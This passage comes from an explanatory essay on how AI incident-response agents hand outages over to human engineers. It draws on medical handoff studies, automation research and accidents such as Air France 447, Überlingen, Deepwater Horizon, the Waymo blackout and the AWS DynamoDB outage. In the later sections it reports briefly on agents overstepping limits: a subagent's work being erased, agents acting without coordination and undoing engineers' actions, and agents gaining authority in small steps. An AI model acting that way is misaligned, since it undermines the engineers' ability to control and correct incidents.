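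The better briefing could still be wrong about the cause. But the engineer can see that release 418 went out six minutes before the first failures, and can ask why the store took that long to empty. A summary that gave only the conclusion wouldn't have prompted that question.

### Why a full transcript is a poor substitute

An agent could hand over everything instead of choosing what to include. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a context-transfer protocol that includes the full conversation log, the user's original request, any partial results and the state of the task when it failed. A second program, which monitors the agent for signs of failure, adds a summary of the agent's "thought process", covering what the agent was trying to do, why it needs a person and which warning sign triggered the handoff.

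The summary is the most useful part. But Xu designed the protocol for people whose automated task has stalled, so it has no separate lines for actions still running or alarms switched off. Its handoffs were also barely tested. The share of successful runs rose from 75.8% to 83.6% with the watching program, but only three of those 517 runs ended in a handoff, and only one of the three succeeded. The average run took about a tenth of a millisecond, so no one could have been reading the summaries during the test.

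A transcript takes too long to read during an incident. Palcuie's London team hands over to the American West Coast at 6 p.m., when the channel may contain 200 to 400 messages from that day. At ten seconds each, 300 messages would take 50 minutes to read. Claude condenses the day's messages into one paragraph with links to the original threads, which Palcuie calls probably the "most uncomplicated win" available. The summary works only because the engineers write down their debugging in the channel as they go.

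A transcript also records theories in the order the agent held them, so a responder who stops halfway may accept one that the agent later dropped. Even the agent may struggle with the full record. Somarouthu reports that long investigations at Kiro fail because the model's context window fills up before anything else goes wrong.

The evidence still has to be easy to reach, because any line in the briefing could be wrong and an engineer who has to search for the evidence at 3 a.m. probably won't. Budichenko warns that people already approve AI suggestions without checking them. At Kiro, the agent links every claim it posts to the query behind it. Google's alert agents also link each finding to its source, and when Google's mitigation agent gives up, it posts a summary of its whole investigation for the engineer who takes over.

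Google has some evidence that this kind of information helps. One of its systems gives the on-call engineer a single credible lead on the cause, steps for verifying it, and links to the relevant logs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison, engineers using the system brought incidents under control 10% faster. The improvement is modest, but controlled comparisons in real incidents are rare. The researchers don't report how often the lead was wrong or what happened when it was.

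A good link opens the exact reading the agent relied on. It should preserve the result as well as the query, because the same query run 20 minutes later may return something different. But a link can only confirm what the agent wrote, and can't lead a responder to a fact the agent left out. Palcuie's graph, for example, would have supported "requests doubled".

### How accurate AI-written handoffs are

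Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, had three senior emergency physicians rate handoff notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. They rated two notes for each patient, one that a physician wrote and one that software assembled, using a language model to write the narrative parts.

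The AI-written notes were usable but worse than the physicians' notes. They scored 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.36, and had a higher rate of incorrect content (9.6% against 2.0%). The model rarely invented anything, and its few inventions posed little or no risk. Missing information and faulty logic were more serious. In 8.7% of their ratings, reviewers judged that missing information in the AI-written notes could cause significant harm, and in 7.3% they judged that faulty logic could. The physicians' notes received no such ratings for either problem. None of the problems was life-threatening.

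Automated scoring, based on measures such as overlap with reference notes, had ranked the AI-written notes higher. A company that tests its agent's briefings only with such scores could be badly misled.

The model was a small version of Llama 2, which is now very old. A newer study, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), compared one-sentence summaries of 99 emergency patients written by GPT-4o and by physicians. Other physicians, who didn't know who had written each summary, rated GPT-4o's higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40) and completeness (3.69 against 3.25). They preferred GPT-4o's summary in 50 cases and the physician's in 38.

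Better models probably explain part of the difference from the earlier result, but the task was also easier, because a one-sentence summary of a patient's history contains less reasoning than a handoff note. The reviewers also checked both versions only against older hospital notes, so they couldn't confirm anything a physician had learned at the bedside. In early trials, the model confused past events with the current visit until the researchers gave it examples to follow. An agent that reads old incident reports could make the same mistake, which is one reason to timestamp every fact.

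AI-written summaries still often leave out important facts. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a program that searches for these omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently reviewed the program's ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries, and both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them. When a language model did the searching, both confirmed an omission in only 12, so using a second model to check the first would have missed many omissions. But the clinicians often disagreed about what mattered. Of the program's 250 candidates, 141 were confirmed by at least one clinician and only 71 by both.

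*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites a study by Genes and colleagues in which emergency staff found omissions and mischaracterisations in AI-written handoffs. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a more reassuring ten-week pilot at Stanford, in which 11 hospital doctors used AI-written summaries and the researchers found a low potential for harm.

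In an outage, ordinary software can use the agent's logs to fill in the briefing's lines for changes, actions in progress and silenced alarms, so the model only has to write the explanation. Hartman's team similarly used fixed rules to copy test results and medications into the note.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design at three hospitals in Taiwan. The software retrieves the data for each section separately, including tests that are still pending, and instructs the model to use only that data. Several sections have a set phrase, such as "No surgical records available", for when there is nothing to report.

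Mistakes in a briefing can also outlast the incident. Kiro's agent receives stored corrections at the start of every session, and Somarouthu admits the program collecting them once accepted whatever text was pending. Palcuie has seen a "loss of truth" when unchecked AI-written reviews of outages spread through a company. His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a person wherever it isn't certain, and nobody treats the review as official until people have resolved every to-do. The same markers would work in a briefing, but only where Claude notices that it's uncertain.

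Most of these systems depend on a person to catch the model's mistakes, but that person can introduce problems too. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports on a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes. Notes that physicians wrote with a model's help scored higher for completeness (4.23) than notes they wrote without it (4.03), but lower than the model's own drafts (4.34). The physicians had presumably cut some details that the reviewers wanted.

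A quick check may also catch very little. In the Taiwanese hospitals, a model drafts each handover document and a nurse must confirm it before it becomes final. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. The new times include the model's drafting, so on the fastest shifts a nurse had about a minute to check more than a dozen sections. Chen and colleagues left measuring reliability to future work.

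## Whether the person is ready to take over

An accurate briefing doesn't guarantee a good takeover. An engineer may read that a store of card details has emptied and not remember what fills it, because agents have dealt with every similar fault for the past year. Researchers knew long before AI agents were put on call that people who haven't been running a system tend to take it over badly.

### Bainbridge's ironies

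*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants where a computer handled normal running and a human operator had to step in when something went wrong. Designers often considered operators unreliable and automated as much as they could, which left operators with the rest. This took away the easy parts of the job and could make the difficult parts harder.

One reason a person may not be ready to take over is that skills fade. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has only been watching a computer may be a beginner again. When a reading looks odd, that operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last adjustment was wrong. They also take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need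 more skill than usual.

Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, and people acquire it mainly by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. Most of today's on-call engineers likewise learned to fix outages before agents did it for them.

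Operators who take over also lack what Bainbridge called "working storage", a current picture of the process. It consists less of readings than of conclusions, such as what the process will probably do next and what the operator has already decided to do about it. This picture takes time to build, so operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early. An operator who has to act immediately has very little information to go on.

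A person who has been watching the whole time may still not be ready to take over. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer whose job is to follow an agent's routine updates all night will probably stop taking them in.

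Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a service is leaking memory, an agent may keep customers happy for weeks by restarting it every hour, and then hand it over when the leak is much worse. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual trends and to "fail obviously". For an agent, this would mean reporting how often it has made the same repair, even if the repair worked every time.

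She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge didn't measure how quickly skills fade, but events and experiments have since tested several parts of her argument.

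### Practice for on-call engineers

*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies the argument to software. Engineers safely learn how their systems behave and fail by handling routine incidents, and agents now handle more of these. Kalache predicts that the average incident will get shorter but complex ones will take much longer, because the engineers solving them will have lost touch with their systems.

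He doesn't offer data, and a team could easily misread its own. Suppose it has 80 incidents a year that take 20 minutes each and 20 that take two hours, for an average of 40 minutes. If an agent takes over all the short ones, the average for incidents that people handle triples to two hours, though nobody has become worse at the job. To test the prediction, the team would have to compare hard incidents with similarly hard ones from before it had the agent.

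Agents can also make people better prepared. An engineer who didn't get up at 2 a.m. for a capacity problem is more alert for a serious outage the next day, and an agent that does the routine work during an outage leaves the engineer free to think. Bainbridge cited some evidence for this from a study by Johannsen and Rouse. Pilots reported planning more deeply with an autopilot when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because they didn't have to fly it at the same time. But in abnormal weather they planned less with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with the weather for them. So an agent that keeps customers' traffic flowing might help an engineer think about the fault, while one that also diagnoses the fault might lead the engineer to think about it less.

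Agents can also support training, since an engineer can ask one which signals it examined and why it chose a diagnosis. Kalache likes this but doesn't think explanation can replace practice, and he prefers simulated incidents. Rootly, the incident-software company he works for, has built some with a partner, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. In these simulations, an engineer leads the response to an outage at an imaginary online shop, while language models play the chief executive and other colleagues who want answers.

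Kalache's model is aviation. American airline captains must have training or a proficiency check every six months, and they practise engine failures even though a modern turbine engine shuts down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours. He also describes TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misidentified a problem with one engine and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Kalache uses the crash to show why pilots need to react correctly, but airline pilots train for engine failures, so it also suggests that training does not guarantee a correct reaction.

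A team could get some practice without a simulator. On one low-risk daytime incident a week, the agent could withhold its diagnosis until an engineer has reached their own, and the engineer could then compare the two. This would make a few minor incidents longer, but the engineer would be practising on the real system.

### Taking control before understanding

The most thorough measurements of takeovers come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sat in a simulated self-driving car until an alert or a hazard required them to take over, and researchers timed how long they took to brake, steer or press a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

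| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, against not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| More time available, against less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert with sound, against a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

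The figures for closed eyes and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of having more time suggests that drivers partly choose when to take over, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

These times end with the driver's first action, which doesn't require much understanding. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, or an understanding of what is happening around the car. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them is approximate, but a driver can evidently turn the wheel before knowing whether the next lane is clear.

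Drivers' takeover times don't apply to outages, because a driver is already in the seat and knows how to drive, while an engineer may be asleep and may never have seen the failing service. The order in which drivers become ready probably still applies. An engineer can acknowledge a page, log in and confirm that they are now the incident commander within a minute or two, and still have no idea why payments are failing. Teams often track how fast people acknowledge pages because it's easy to measure, but it's a poor guide to readiness. A better measure would be the time until the engineer can correctly describe the fault and the next decision.

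Planning for the average person would also be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages had much more variation between drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that this variation makes it hard to decide how much time to give drivers. An agent that allows ten minutes because its engineers take ten minutes on average will often give them too little time.

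Air traffic control gives a better idea of how long the risk lasts in a job where people work for hours. *Passing the Baton* (Parke, Hobbs and Kanki) cites a finding that a quarter of operational errors at American radar centres came in the first 15 minutes after one controller relieved another. The size of the added risk depends on how long controllers work between handovers. If they change every hour and a half, the first 15 minutes are a sixth of the time, and errors are about two-thirds more frequent per minute then than afterwards. So the risk is higher, but not overwhelmingly so, for controllers who have just had a proper briefing and do the job every day.

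### Air France 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had no briefing when their autopilot disconnected. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs what happened.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
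|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the speed sensors. The autopilot disconnects, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls. |
| 02:10:51 | The aircraft has climbed steeply and lost speed. The stall warning starts to sound continuously. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everybody on board. |

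The fault that started this lasted about a minute at most, and then all the speed readings were valid again. But in less than a minute the co-pilot had raised the nose so far that the aircraft was leaving the range of conditions in which it could fly.

The disconnection left the co-pilots in control with almost no information about its cause. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message on the screens made this clear. The pilots noticed the disconnection first and had to work out the reason while flying by hand. They realised within about ten seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but a stream of other messages seems to have convinced them that the problem was more complicated.

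They also lacked practice. Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings within the past year, but neither had practised this or flying by hand at high altitude. The exercise also left out the many messages they saw that night, which may be why they didn't connect the situation with the procedure they had learned. Engineers whose simulated outages always show the same symptoms may likewise fail to recognise the same fault when it looks different.

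The captain had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience, but he had missed the critical 97 seconds before he returned to the cockpit. The aircraft was then close to the altitude at which he had left it, so the altitude reading alone looked normal. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". BEA thinks he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, but there was no time. The stall warning also misled the crew, because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell too low and came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

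The sensors, the design of the warnings and the airline's training all contributed to the accident, so it can't be blamed on the pilots or the automation alone. BEA describes the pilots' initial surprise as normal for any crew, and in earlier cases of lost speed readings other crews had also dismissed stall warnings and not used the emergency manoeuvre. By the time the captain returned, even a perfect briefing would probably have been too late.

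An AI agent can hand over just as abruptly if its credentials expire or its model becomes unavailable halfway through a repair. A separate program should then tell the responder that the agent has stopped, why, and what it was doing. The responder also needs something safe to do before they understand the fault. Pilots without speed readings, for example, set a suitable pitch and thrust. For an outage, the team might decide in advance to pause all software releases and make no other changes for the first few minutes, unless the damage is growing quickly.

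### Keeping the on-call person up to date

Patterson and colleagues describe how space shuttle mission control kept people on call ready to take over. Two people were on call each day, for 12 hours each, and each had to receive a 15-minute update every day so that they could accept responsibility quickly if the controllers on duty needed them. The updates kept their knowledge of the mission no more than about a day old, without requiring them to watch the displays all day.

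The same arrangement would suit on-call engineers, with an agent preparing an update that could cover recent releases, safeguards that are switched off, and faults the agent keeps having to repair. A daily update takes 105 minutes of the engineer's time a week. If it makes one takeover a week ten minutes faster, it's worthwhile only if preventing a minute of outage is worth more than about ten minutes of an engineer's time. That's probably true for a payment system but not for an internal wiki. An engineer who can take over faster also gives the agent more reason to ask before acting, since the delay does less harm.

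During an incident, the updates need to be more frequent. An agent that suspects it will need help could send the engineer a few lines every ten minutes while it keeps investigating. This works during the day, but at night the agent would have to wake somebody to keep them informed.

People can start to skim routine updates. To keep the engineer's attention, the agent could end each update with a contingency question like those I-PASS uses, such as what the engineer would do if the main database failed that night.

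Some evidence suggests that written notes alone prepare people poorly to take over. Parke and colleagues had 50 people replace corroded nuts and washers on sets of bolts, and each person had to hand over half-finished work after ten minutes. People who received only written notes got an average of 6.2 out of eight bolts wrong. People who also had a conversation got 3.5 wrong, and adding a video or audio recording to the notes helped almost as much. The people who left only notes had written the most, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

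Since nobody can question a recording, Parke and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit came from cues such as tone and gesture, which an agent's synthetic voice might not provide. The task was also physical, so a recording could show things that are hard to write down. Still, a team whose agent communicates only through tickets could try having the engineer talk to it, and check whether the engineer then makes fewer mistakes.

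### When many agents ask at once

In the cases so far, one agent has needed one person. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of driverless taxis needed people at the same time. Their operator, Waymo, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the traffic jams.

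SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

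Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Even if all 70 had been free to help San Francisco, each would have had more than 20 stalled cars to handle.

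It's hard to know how many remote assistants would be enough. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but that none disclosed how often its staff intervene. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo says it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it got.

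An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue grows. Three engineers each take six minutes to answer an agent's request, so together they can answer 30 an hour. Normally, 15 requests arrive an hour. Then a shared database slows down, and for the next hour the agents send two requests a minute.

| Minutes since the slowdown | Requests received | Answered | Waiting | Wait for the newest request |
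|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 36 minutes |
| 30 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 60 | 120 | 30 | 90 | 3 hours |

If requests then fall back to 15 an hour, the engineers can reduce the backlog by only 15 an hour and need another six hours to clear it. Doubling the number of engineers from the start would still leave 60 requests waiting after the first hour.

Answering related requests together helps far more. If 110 of the 120 requests are about the database and one decision settles them all, the engineers have only 11 decisions to make in that hour. This requires a program that recognises the common cause and combines the requests. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, makes a similar point about the blackout. Some taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could depend on which car moved first, which may be difficult for a system that treats each car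 as independent. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively, and has told the city that it now sorts problems by priority.

Agents shouldn't all respond to a long queue by acting alone. By the threshold rule, a three-hour wait could justify acting on a fairly weak guess. But agents that use the same model and read the same slow database will probably make the same guess, and if it's wrong, a hundred of them will make the same mistake at once. Waiting can also be unsafe when many agents do it, because 1,500 taxis that stop when unsure can block a fire engine, even though one would only be a nuisance. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park. A team should choose a default that is safe even if all its agents follow it at once.

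The number of tasks waiting can also determine who decides. Bainbridge described an experiment by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over decisions once a pilot who was flying by hand had one other task waiting, or three if the autopilot was flying. She added that people sometimes override a computer more when they are busy, even though this gives them more work. She also wrote that they need to know which tasks the computer has taken and how it is handling them, or they will have the same problems as a human team that hasn't agreed who does what.

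## How unclear command leads to duplicated and dropped actions

When an agent and a responder haven't settled who is in command, they tend to duplicate some actions and drop others. Duplication here means that two parties both take an action that should happen once, or take actions that undo each other. A needed action is dropped when nobody takes it because each party believes it's the other's job.

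The table again uses the payment outage in which an agent has rolled back release 418 and an engineer has just joined. Many of the 03:00 subscription renewals will probably fail unless somebody postpones them. The last column gives a real case of each kind.

| Who is in command | What happens in the payment outage | Result | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe they are | The engineer logs in, assumes command and reinstalls release 418 to test a theory. The agent sees the bad release return and rolls it back again. | Conflicting actions | Mid-air collision over Überlingen, 2002 |
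| Each holds part of it | Only the engineer may postpone renewals, and only the agent may restart servers. Each waits for the other to go first. | A delayed or dropped action | Disconnecting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, 2010 |
| Neither believes they are | The agent pages the engineer and stops. The engineer reads "agent investigating" and goes back to sleep. Nobody postpones the renewals. | A dropped action | Fighting the fire on the Deepwater Horizon |
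| Command changed, and someone wasn't told | The engineer takes over and restarts the servers. A second agent is still following the first one's instructions and restarts them again. | A duplicated action | Amazon's cloud outage, October 2025 |

Each party in the table acts sensibly on a wrong belief about the other, so more skilful engineers or better models wouldn't necessarily prevent these mistakes.

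### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reconstructs what happened. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both jets, which also carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

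| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. |

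The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either set of orders alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. The controller had noticed the danger too late to guarantee the required distance, but the two aircraft ended up at the same height only because of the second set of orders.

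Both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual required crews to obey TCAS. The manufacturer's guide was ambiguous because it described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also stressed that crews should obey it over a controller.

The controller also had little chance of learning of the TCAS orders. The Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending only 13 seconds before the collision, when the controller was at another screen ten feet away, guiding in a late arrival.

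In November 2003, the UN's aviation agency ICAO changed its regulations so that a TCAS order takes precedence over a controller's, as MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts. German investigators had asked for this after the collision, as had Japan in its report on a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft. The rule doesn't imply that an AI agent should outrank an engineer in an emergency, because TCAS has one narrow job, acts only when other protections have failed, and coordinates its orders to both aircraft. An AI agent working on an outage has a much broader job, and nothing coordinates its actions with the engineer's. A closer equivalent to TCAS would be a simple safeguard that cuts off traffic when a database is about to run out of space. A team could reasonably let that safeguard overrule both the agent and the engineer, provided that both know the rule and can see when the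 safeguard has acted.

### Two people in charge of the Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a floating oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had two commanders. An offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The captain was in charge while it was travelling, and was also supposed to take over in an emergency. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), this arrangement existed because the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had made a clerical error and listed it as the wrong type of vessel.

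On 20 April 2010, gas from the well exploded and 11 of the crew died. The rig had an emergency disconnect system, which was meant to seal the well and release the rig from it, cutting off the fire's fuel. The captain was in the control room, showing visiting executives around, and the manager was in his cabin. The attempt to disconnect then went as follows:

1. The supervisor of the underwater equipment arrived and announced that he was disconnecting.
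2. The captain told him to calm down and said that they were not disconnecting.
3. The supervisor went to the panel anyway. A colleague there first said that the crew had shut the well, then agreed that he should "hit the button", and he did.
4. About five minutes later, the manager arrived. The captain asked him for permission to disconnect, received it and gave the order.
5. The supervisor replied, "I already hit it."

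The rig's operations manual allowed the captain and the manager to transfer command verbally, provided they noted the time and, if possible, announced the change over the loudspeakers. They didn't do this. The captain also didn't know that he had the authority to disconnect the rig, so he was waiting for someone else's permission while the supervisor, who had the ability to disconnect it but not the authority, acted without permission.

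The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reports testimony from Daun Winslow, a senior official at the rig's owner, Transocean, that crew members were also waiting for orders to disconnect. Another witness, asked about knowing who is in charge in an emergency, replied, "It never occurred to me to ask." The same witness acknowledged that the company had no written policies on handing over command. The manual did contain a procedure, but it was little use if people didn't know about it.

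The confusion probably didn't change the outcome. The system had no hydraulic power, so the disconnect signal never left the panel, and an order given immediately after the explosions would presumably have failed too. The U.S. Coast Guard says only that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision. But if the system had been working and the supervisor had obeyed the captain, the well would have fed the fire for at least five more minutes.

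Repeating the order did no harm either, because the supervisor knew he had already pressed the button. An agent that receives the same instruction from two people might carry it out twice. Pausing new releases twice would hardly matter, but refunding 60,000 customers twice would.

### When nobody takes command

The Deepwater Horizon burned for a day and a half, and 11 vessels came to spray water on it. The Coast Guard's policy was to put search and rescue first, so it didn't direct the firefighting. Transocean had only an introductory guidance document for salvage, and it didn't name anyone at the scene to direct the vessels. More than 24 hours passed before a salvage contractor began to coordinate them.

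Until then, the vessels poured huge quantities of water onto the rig without anyone carefully considering how much would collect inside the hull and whether the rig would still float. Each crew could see the fire and knew how to fight it, but working out the combined effect of the water was nobody's job, so it was dropped. The rig sank on the second morning. It's unclear whether the water made it sink sooner, because without the water the heat might have destroyed the structure first.

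Suppose a service has ten servers and needs at least seven to keep up. An AI agent restarts two of them, which is safe because eight are still running. At the same moment, an engineer restarts two others for a different reason, leaving only six, and the service overloads. The agent and the engineer could each have checked their own action carefully without seeing the problem. Several AI agents working at once could easily make the same mistake.

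A lack of command can also lead to uncoordinated changes, as in the fictional outage that Google uses to teach incident management. Mary, the on-call engineer, is handling a service that is failing in one data centre after another. She restores the previous release, which doesn't help, and then wakes Josephine, who wrote most of the code, with a phone call. Two colleagues start looking around the system from their own computers. Vice presidents demand to know when the service will be back, and one suggests increasing the page size.

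Josephine phones a colleague, Malcolm, without telling Mary. He is certain he can improve the remaining servers' performance by changing how they use their processors, so he makes the change. The servers restart with the new setting and then crash.

Google calls what Malcolm did "freelancing". He could change the system and meant well, but he hadn't coordinated with Mary, who was supposedly in charge of troubleshooting. She didn't know he was involved, so she couldn't coordinate with him either, and she was too busy with the technical problem to tell anybody what she had tried. Malcolm might have given his colleagues a useful idea if he had proposed the change instead of making it.

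In Google's improved version, Mary asks her colleague Sabrina to take command as soon as the second data centre fails. Sabrina tells the other engineers to put Mary's tasks first and to let Mary know about anything else they do. When Mary finds that the old release doesn't help, a colleague reports it in the chat and Sabrina copies the message into the incident document. This could prevent a duplicated action, because the next engineer to have the same idea can see that it has already failed.

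The story illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence that it works, since Google wrote both endings. But an AI agent could easily end up in Malcolm's position. Someone might ask a general coding agent for ideas during an outage and forget it has write access. The incident commander may not know the agent is there.

### Amazon's outdated plan

The fourth kind of confusion occurs when one party is still acting on outdated information. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a clear example, though it involves ordinary automation rather than AI agents.

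DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on. To reach it, a program first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which addresses DNS should contain. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the work continues if one fails.

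Late on 19 October 2025, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It was, so A started applying the plan but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picked up one of the newer plans, applied it quickly everywhere and began deleting old plans.
4. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia and replaced the newer plan with its own, much older one.
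5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. By then that plan was in force, so the address had nothing behind it.

Programs could no longer find DynamoDB. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand. They took 50 minutes to identify the directory as the source of the problem and more than two and a half hours to restore it. Knock-on failures lasted until the following afternoon.

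Enactor A checked that its plan was current, but only once, at the start, and the plan was out of date by the time it acted. A person can make the same mistake. An engineer who confirms at 02:50 that nobody else is restarting servers can't assume that's still true at 03:00. The check has to happen at the moment of each change, preferably in the system that receives the change, because that system can reject commands from anyone whose authority has ended.

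Enactor B contributed to the outage by deleting very old plans without allowing for another Enactor putting one back into use. B had just replaced them all, so deleting them would otherwise have been harmless. Similarly, an agent that cleans up after its own repair may delete the backup that an engineer has just started restoring from.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. Before turning them back on, it intended to fix the timing fault and add protections against applying an incorrect plan. It didn't announce that it would reduce the three Enactors to one, which would have removed the conflict but also the backup.

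### What researchers know about agents and engineers

None of these cases involved an AI agent, but small conflicts between agents are already happening. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes one from September 2026. A coding agent added 25 draft posts to a file in a shared project folder, and the agent that had started it then ran a command that erased them all. This was a nuisance, not a crisis, but as in the Amazon outage, one process removed work that another had just done.

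Research on conflicts between agents and on-call engineers has barely begun. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) look at AI agents in delivery pipelines, the chains of programs that build, test and release a company's code. They warn that unclear authority during an incident "can delay mitigation or produce conflicting actions" and call for research on preventing this. They offer no examples or measurements, and rank coordination between people and agents last of four research priorities.

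Barnes and colleagues' first priority is to control what they call control-plane authority, the power to change a pipeline's rules, such as who must approve a release or when the system rolls one back. Data-plane authority covers individual repairs, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. They found no documented system that lets an agent change the rules without a person's approval. But they worry that companies will extend agents' authority in small steps that each seem reasonable, until agents effectively decide what gets released.

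This order of priorities makes sense for governing software over the long term. During an outage, though, data-plane authority is enough to cause a conflict, because without changing any rules, an agent can rerun a deployment that an engineer has just cancelled.

The distinction is still useful to a responder. An agent works faster than an engineer, so an engineer who competes with it through individual repairs will probably lose. With control-plane authority, the engineer can instead freeze all deployments, which removes the agent's speed advantage.

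Barnes and colleagues also suggest what tests of these agents should report, including how often people override them and how often they introduce new faults. It would be good to count accidental conflicts too. A team could search its logs for cases where one party reversed the other's action within, say, 15 minutes, and check whether the second party knew about the first action. An override is deliberate, so counting only overrides would miss cases where neither party realised they were working against each other.

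### When responders have to fight the agent

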